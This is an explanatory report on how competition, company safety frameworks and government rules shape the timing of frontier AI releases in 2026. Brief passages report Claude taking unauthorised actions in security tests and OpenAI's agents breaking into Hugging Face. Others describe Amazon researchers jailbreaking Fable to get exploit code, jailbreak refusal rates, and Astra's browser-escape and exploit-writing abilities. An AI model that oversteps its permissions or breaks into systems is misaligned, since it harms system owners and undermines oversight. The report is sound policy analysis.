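### The incentive to release first

A numerical example shows why a company might release early even if it would prefer everyone to wait. Two firms each choose whether to release a model now or wait. If one releases first, it earns 95 and the other earns 45. If they release at the same time, now or later, each earns 70. Each model is expected to do 50 points of harm if its developer releases it now and 20 if the developer waits and improves the safeguards.

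Most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the firm, and the firm bears the rest through lawsuits or lost customers. The table shows the firm's earnings after subtracting its share of the harm.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Its choice | If the rival releases now | If the rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth | Release now | 70 − 5 = 65 | 95 − 5 = 90 |
| One-tenth | Wait | 45 − 2 = 43 | 70 − 2 = 68 |
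| All | Release now | 70 − 50 = 20 | 95 − 50 = 45 |
| All | Wait | 45 − 20 = 25 | 70 − 20 = 50 |

A firm that bears a tenth of the harm does better to release now, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release and end up with 65 each, although they would have had 68 each if both had waited. Releasing now always brings in 25 more and causes 30 more harm, so a firm does better to wait, whatever its rival does, once it bears more than five-sixths of the harm.

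The firms together earn 140 in every case, so early release only moves money between them while total harm rises from 40 to 100. The example leaves out what users gain from having a model sooner. If this gain is worth more than 30 points for each model, early release is better for society as well, which is the strongest argument against delaying a model with modest risks.

The same numbers can be used to assess Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. In the example, a firm that waits alone loses 22 points of profit but cuts total harm from 100 to 70, so waiting does help, provided the harm from each model is separate. If attackers moved to the rival's model instead, total harm might hardly fall, and Kaplan would be nearly right. Defenders of competitor clauses also assume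 that attackers can easily replace one model with another. That assumption is more plausible for a hacker comparing two similar services than for an honest user harmed by bad advice, whose injury adds to the total whichever company gave the advice.

A pledge to wait only if the rival waits too would solve the problem in this example. Each firm would then be choosing between 65 and 68. But the pledge works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and companies usually train their models in secret.

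### Two formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has more reason to take a risk. Openness may therefore intensify a race if it reveals how close a rival is to finishing, though it may calm one if it shows that the rival has kept a promise to wait.

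*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats safety as a question of timing, as in the example above, but lets firms release at any moment. It assumes that a model improves quickly at first and then more slowly during development, and that it does less harm as it improves. It also assumes that income is worth less the later it arrives, and that the first firm to release gets more than half of the market.

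Invented numbers can illustrate Qi's formulas. Suppose a model reaches 63% of its highest possible quality after a year and 86% after two, future income loses about 10% of its value each year, and the first firm gets 60% of the market. A firm with no rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91% of the highest quality. With a rival, being first becomes the better option after less than nine months, when the model has reached only 51%. From then on, each firm wants to release just before the other, so neither can risk waiting longer. A larger advantage from being first would make the release even earlier.

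Qi concludes that competing firms release earlier than would be best for society, and that having more firms makes this worse. Companies could sustain a voluntary delay if everyone could observe it and detect cheating.

Qi's claim that a compulsory waiting period would backfire also looks doubtful. Qi argues that firms would declare unfinished models ready so that the wait would start sooner. But if both firms face the same wait, it reduces the value of every option in Qi's model by the same proportion, so it should not make finishing early more attractive.

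Qi's model also fits accidents better than misuse. Qi assumes that a better AI model does less harm and that a perfect one does none. But an AI model that is better at programming can do more harm, because it is also more useful to hackers. Extra time reduces misuse only if the company uses it to work on safeguards or give defenders a head start.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. The company suspended internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

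After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused part of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate and monitor its systems better. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls, but one large training run for future versions of Astra did not restart until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also found a way to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer when someone opened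 a web file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, but a company has little commercial reason to rate its product too dangerous for ordinary release. It also tested Astra with the access it gives approved security professionals, not the version the public uses.

#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

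OpenAI's rule in April 2025 was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August it took the narrower step of suspending only the activities that fell short of the new controls, and continued the rest.

This may still have complied with the rule. In early August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be at the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. But the framework did not define sufficient safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The September 1 announcement lists safeguards and test results but gives no pass mark. OpenAI therefore had to decide what was good enough while deciding whether to release a finished product, which setting thresholds in advance should prevent.

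#### What the refusal rates mean

OpenAI's clearest figure on misuse comes from jailbreak tests, in which people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five.

This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and would almost certainly succeed against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a trick will probably refuse similar ones. A request that the model doesn't refuse must also get past separate classifiers, and OpenAI can ban an account that keeps trying.

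Astra is also more useful to an attacker who gets past its refusals. If each success with Astra caused five times as much harm as one with Sol, Astra's higher refusal rate would not quite offset the added harm. Nobody knows the ratio of harm per success, so the refusal rate cannot show whether Astra was safer to release than Sol.

As well as relying on refusals, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through its trusted access programme, Daybreak Blue. Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic had accepted a similar drawback with Fable's classifiers in June.

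#### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning and two days after it confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes further jailbreak tests by staff and outsiders, including checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. Anthropic had waited nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview before selling a filtered model of the same class.

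The two periods are not directly comparable. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards with each launch since February, when it released its first model at the High level. Mythos-class models had been on sale since June, and Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 a few days before Astra came out, so a longer delay would have kept fewer new abilities from attackers than in April. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but developers could use similar reasoning to justify every launch in a series.

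OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating. Astra later impressed users, and OpenAI would have lost some of that advantage by waiting until winter. There is no public evidence that commercial pressure changed a safety decision, and OpenAI did delay parts of the model's development and release.

OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of the three announcements, although GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, gave it an obvious opportunity to do so. Instead, it described Astra's protections as stronger than those of its earlier models. OpenAI's framework led to a public warning, a partial pause and restricted access, but it gave no one outside the company the power to decide that 27 days was too short.

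### What Anthropic delayed in November

Both companies had slowed some of their work by early September. Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions in security tests, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping." In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a further delay, but news organisations disagreed about what he had delayed.

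Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company was pausing the release of new models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the two accounts, reporting a six-week delay of a release.

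The essay describes three separate delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces its paragraph on training, and CyberScoop quotes its paragraph on release.

| What Anthropic delayed | Amodei's reason | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model | To protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values | At least six weeks, from November to January |
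| General release of new frontier models, including some planned launches | The misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No period given |

The six-week delay therefore applies to training, and the delay most directly relevant to misuse has no fixed end. Better protection of the model's weights would also help prevent misuse, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay in training.

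#### How much the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would be giving up almost half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

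Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a reputation for caution would attract customers, or that six weeks would make little difference to a company that could keep selling its existing models. A single morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. But it suggests that a listed company can announce a short delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

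Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which might let them check whether the company kept its word.

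#### Voluntary restraint and its critics

In February, Anthropic had dropped from its policy the commitment to pause that might have required such a delay. The company held back anyway, nine months after Kaplan had argued that restraint by one developer would not help. Amodei gives a reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: Anthropic wants to start a "Race to the Top" by showing that a careful practice is possible, so that competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. He writes that companies soon take an interest in a practice when recruits who turned them down tell them it attracted them to Anthropic.

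This would change the payoffs in the earlier example. If caution attracts enough employees and customers, a firm that waits no longer loses 25 points of revenue to its rival. The rise in Anthropic's share price fits this idea, but a fairer test would be whether rivals delay their own models when no security incident or dangerous test result explains the delay.

Amodei admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds the industry up. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into both races, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the most careful company is not careful enough.

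Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can make it safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so in Lifland's view a slowdown that long probably depends on an international agreement, which no company can provide by delaying its own models.

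## Government limits on model releases

A government can set rules for all AI companies, while a company that delays its own model cannot make its rivals wait. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of new models, issued an export order that took two Anthropic models off the market, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers. California, New York and the European Union already had binding laws, which mainly require companies to assess and report risks. Congress is considering bills that could override the state laws.

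### The executive order of June 2

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Claude Mythos and other models with advanced hacking abilities later made his administration more interested in testing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version of a new order amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive. He signed the final version on June 2.

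The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a review with four steps.

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
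3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and it says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at propaganda or planning drone attacks would not qualify for review on those grounds.

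Some government testing had begun earlier. In May, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described agreements under which developers let its testing centre, CAISI, examine their models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. The new order gave an intelligence agency the final decision on which models to cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers might hesitate to submit a model to the NSA, and that companies may not know in advance whether a model meets a secret threshold. Secrecy stops companies from training a model to do well on the test, but it makes a launch harder to plan.

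The agencies finished the framework in early August, and officials presented it to more than a dozen companies on August 4. The White House had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) reported that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public, and that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the rules would entrench the largest closed developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for the framework's publication.

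The review exempts open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw weights after their release. The exemption probably made little difference to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the summer's most capable open models, since their Chinese developers had little reason to join a voluntary American review, but it matters more for future American open models.

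### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on June 12 that the company would need a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within the United States. The controls applied to everyone abroad and to foreign nationals inside the country. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

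The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time and the order also covered its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

#### What Amazon's researchers had found

Researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The official who spoke to Axios described this as a jailbreak of Mythos. Anthropic's account that the model was Fable is more plausible, because Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass.

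Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the flaws as minor and already known. It said the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

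If so, the marginal risk from this particular jailbreak was close to zero. But like Aisle's replication of Mythos Preview's findings in April, the test used known flaws, so it does not show what Fable could find by itself. Anthropic's result for the exploit is stronger, because the weaker models had to do the same task as Fable.

The government also had an argument that did not depend on this jailbreak. The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Nobody could be sure how far the method would extend, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic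 disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

Others suspected that the order continued the dispute over military uses of Claude. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd to withhold the models from Britain while favouring sales of advanced chips to China. No public evidence shows that the order was retaliation, and the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model with similar abilities. Unlike OpenAI, which received its request before launch, Anthropic received an order three days after launch.

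#### The terms of the lifting

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from Lutnick that lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
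- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic now had obligations that no statute imposed. The department could enforce them by withdrawing two of the company's most valuable products.

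The company trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to explain, though CAISI has not published the tests.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could help a government decide when to intervene. But these companies have an interest in keeping the scores low, so someone independent would need to assign them.

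### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

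The preview began on June 26. About 20 organisations had access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They used the model through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it proposed names and the government gave feedback. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9.

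OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, had not reached the Critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not complete a working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but objected to making it the normal process, because customers, security teams and partners abroad would have to wait for tools they needed.

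### How voluntary the review was

After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light," a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company (Axios' *Scoop*). The official cited the June 2 order as barring mandatory licences, but the relevant part of the order states only that it does not itself authorise a licensing requirement. A later clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to require Anthropic to obtain licences.

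A company deciding in July whether to cooperate could compare Anthropic, which had declined to pause and lost both models for more than two weeks, with OpenAI, which had agreed to a preview and launched after 13 days. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, concluded that a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, adds that a company that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

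The comparison does not prove that the government punished Anthropic for refusing. The Amazon report was a separate trigger, and OpenAI had been discussing its launch with officials before June 12. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people, so it might have waited nearly as long even without a request.

Still, a company could not safely treat the review as optional in June 2026. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the result "a backdoor licensing regime." His criticism was reasonable, because an ordinary licensing law would at least state who needs a licence, what evidence counts and how to appeal. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained that companies faced changing instructions instead of clear rules. They asked the White House to explain its criteria and the basis for the order against Anthropic.

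### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic's customers went 19 days without Fable, though they could still use Opus 4.8 and other older models. The order also interrupted Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5. American organisations began to regain access after two weeks, but at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating it for its other partners, including those abroad.

A short interruption can use up a large part of defenders' head start. In the earlier example of open models trailing closed ones by five months, defenders had 76 days to search for flaws, so losing 19 days would cut that time by a quarter. The actual loss was smaller for partners who still had Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

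GPT-5.6's preview caused less disruption because nobody depended on the model yet. But organisations outside the approved group could not use it to test their own systems during those 13 days. If the government had let more security teams into the preview, more organisations could have done this testing while the model remained unavailable to the general public.

For foreign customers, the larger problem was uncertainty about future access. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to develop Europe's own AI. A German hospital that builds its software on Claude now has to consider that the US government could disable that software overnight by sending a letter. The hospital could avoid that risk by running an open-weight model, which neither its developer nor a government can switch off, but such models have fewer safeguards against misuse.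 An export order meant to keep hacking tools from adversaries may therefore push ordinary customers towards models that nobody can monitor.

Nobody has shown that either restriction prevented an attack, but this is only weak evidence that they failed, because prevented attacks are hard to observe and the government may keep what it knows secret. The administration got a better classifier and a promise of earlier testing, but Anthropic might have agreed to both even if users had kept access to Fable.

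### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first US state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws are similar because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's bill closer to California's law.

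California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

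SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable, but lets the company decide what to promise. A large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause would not by itself have broken the law.

Neither state can stop a release under these laws. New York's legislature had voted to prohibit a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in the negotiations with Hochul.

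### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

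A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and use outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

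| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Company size | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Any size |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
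| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties: August 2, 2025; fines: August 2, 2026 |

Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

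The EU and California differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate in autumn 2026, could face an EU fine of about $2 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is about $1 million, which such a company takes in every eight minutes. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If releasing a model a month early earns $100 million and the chance of a fine is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

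The American laws depend more on embarrassment, lawsuits and the loss of customers who read the disclosures. These pressures may work for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but they are weaker for a developer that gives its model weights away.

All three laws also judge a model's danger roughly by the amount of computing used to train it. A company can calculate this before training, so the rule is easy to apply. But better training methods can make a smaller model dangerous, and the gpt-oss study showed that developers also need to test what a model can do after retraining. The EU can designate a model below its threshold if the model's abilities justify it, whereas the two states would have to change their definitions to cover one.

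### Which kinds of misuse the rules cover

| Rule | Disinformation | Cyberattacks | Weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2 order (voluntary) | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Only catastrophic attacks without meaningful human oversight | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

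#### Disinformation

The EU code is the only one of these rules that names manipulation as a risk developers must assess. It defines manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code places particular emphasis on influence over several turns of conversation, where experiments have also found AI more persuasive than written messages. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own safety framework three months before the code appeared. By signing the code, the company agreed to assess a risk in Europe that its framework no longer covers.

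The category is less relevant to the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed. Dark Clark, the Russian operation, used ChatGPT mostly for office work and forged documents, and polishing a staff report does not require an unusually persuasive model. The AI Act addresses deceptive content separately, by requiring AI output to be marked.

#### Cyberattacks

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hacking counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight. Neither of Anthropic's 2025 cases would have met this definition. The extortionist's demands totaled millions of dollars, and people approved each main step of the espionage campaign.

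This leaves a gap for ordinary misuse, in which a person directs the attack. If two hackers did the same damage with the same model, the law might cover only the attack in which the model was left unattended. The EU code covers offensive hacking more generally, including models that lower the skill an attacker needs. But it still concerns large-scale risks, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with the smaller attacks that make up most recorded cases.

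#### Weapons

The state laws and the EU code focus on weapons of mass destruction, not armed drones. SB 53 could still apply if a model, acting without human oversight, killed more than 50 people in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. However, it excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so California could not use it to object to a Pentagon contract that permits "all lawful uses".

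The AI Act does not apply to systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European arms maker built a targeting system on a general-purpose model, that system would be exempt. The model's developer would still have its ordinary duties if it also sold the model to civilian customers, but those duties would not require anyone to test whether the weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

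### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, lead the main bipartisan effort in the House. In June they circulated a broad draft called the Great American AI Act, and on July 23 they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and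 continuing assessments. Larger developers would have more duties. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development rather than only to the computing used for one model.

The bill would also create a single national standard for catastrophic risk. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the June draft would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models, but let states regulate how people use them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thought the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. If Congress adopted such a clause soon, the clause could override the RAISE Act within months of the act taking effect.

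#### Auditors or a licence

The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the Commerce Department could revoke an evaluator's licence for biased or poor work. The group also expects competition to produce good evaluators, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive one. But a developer in a hurry may also prefer an evaluator that asks few questions, so strictness would depend mainly on how closely the department supervised evaluators.

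The June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a release. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

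In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced model. A year later, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The companies are divided as well. 高 reports that Anthropic wants compulsory tests, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard and hopes that similar laws in California, New York and Illinois will give Congress a template for it. Google proposes an independent body, supported by the industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue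 that early limits on open models would leave the market to a few closed companies.

Each position has some commercial appeal. A company with a large legal and testing staff can afford a licensing process that might stop a start-up. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that favour it. A single standard would save OpenAI money. Commercial interest does not make a position wrong, however, and Anthropic still supported a power to block releases in the statement objecting to the loss of its own models.

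#### Who has to prove what

The strongest reason to let governments block model releases is that disclosure can come too late. An audit that finds a dangerous ability is of limited use if the developer has already published the weights. Even with a hosted model, an attacker may need only a few hours to find flaws that defenders will spend months repairing. Governments could also make every company wait, which would remove the reward for releasing first.

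Supporters of disclosure reply that officials can use a veto for the wrong reasons, and they can point to the order against Fable. The government issued it against a company it was already fighting in court, over a jailbreak it had not documented in writing. An agency also has a reason to be too cautious if officials will blame it for every attack but not for a delayed cure or security fix. Publishing test results lets customers, researchers and rivals judge the risk for themselves.

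A possible compromise would require the government to persuade a court before it could stop a release. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to produce evidence in June, and Anthropic could have answered it before switching off Fable. Courts can move fairly quickly in an emergency, as when a California judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But judges have little experience of testing AI models, and national security evidence may be secret.

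The effect of government limits depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. Existing tests cannot show that a model is safe, so a licensing law that required developers to prove safety could block every frontier model. If the government instead had to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, it might never block a release. A workable rule would have to specify in advance the tests and the results that would stop a release. It would also have to be stricter for open weights than for hosted models, because releasing weights cannot be undone.
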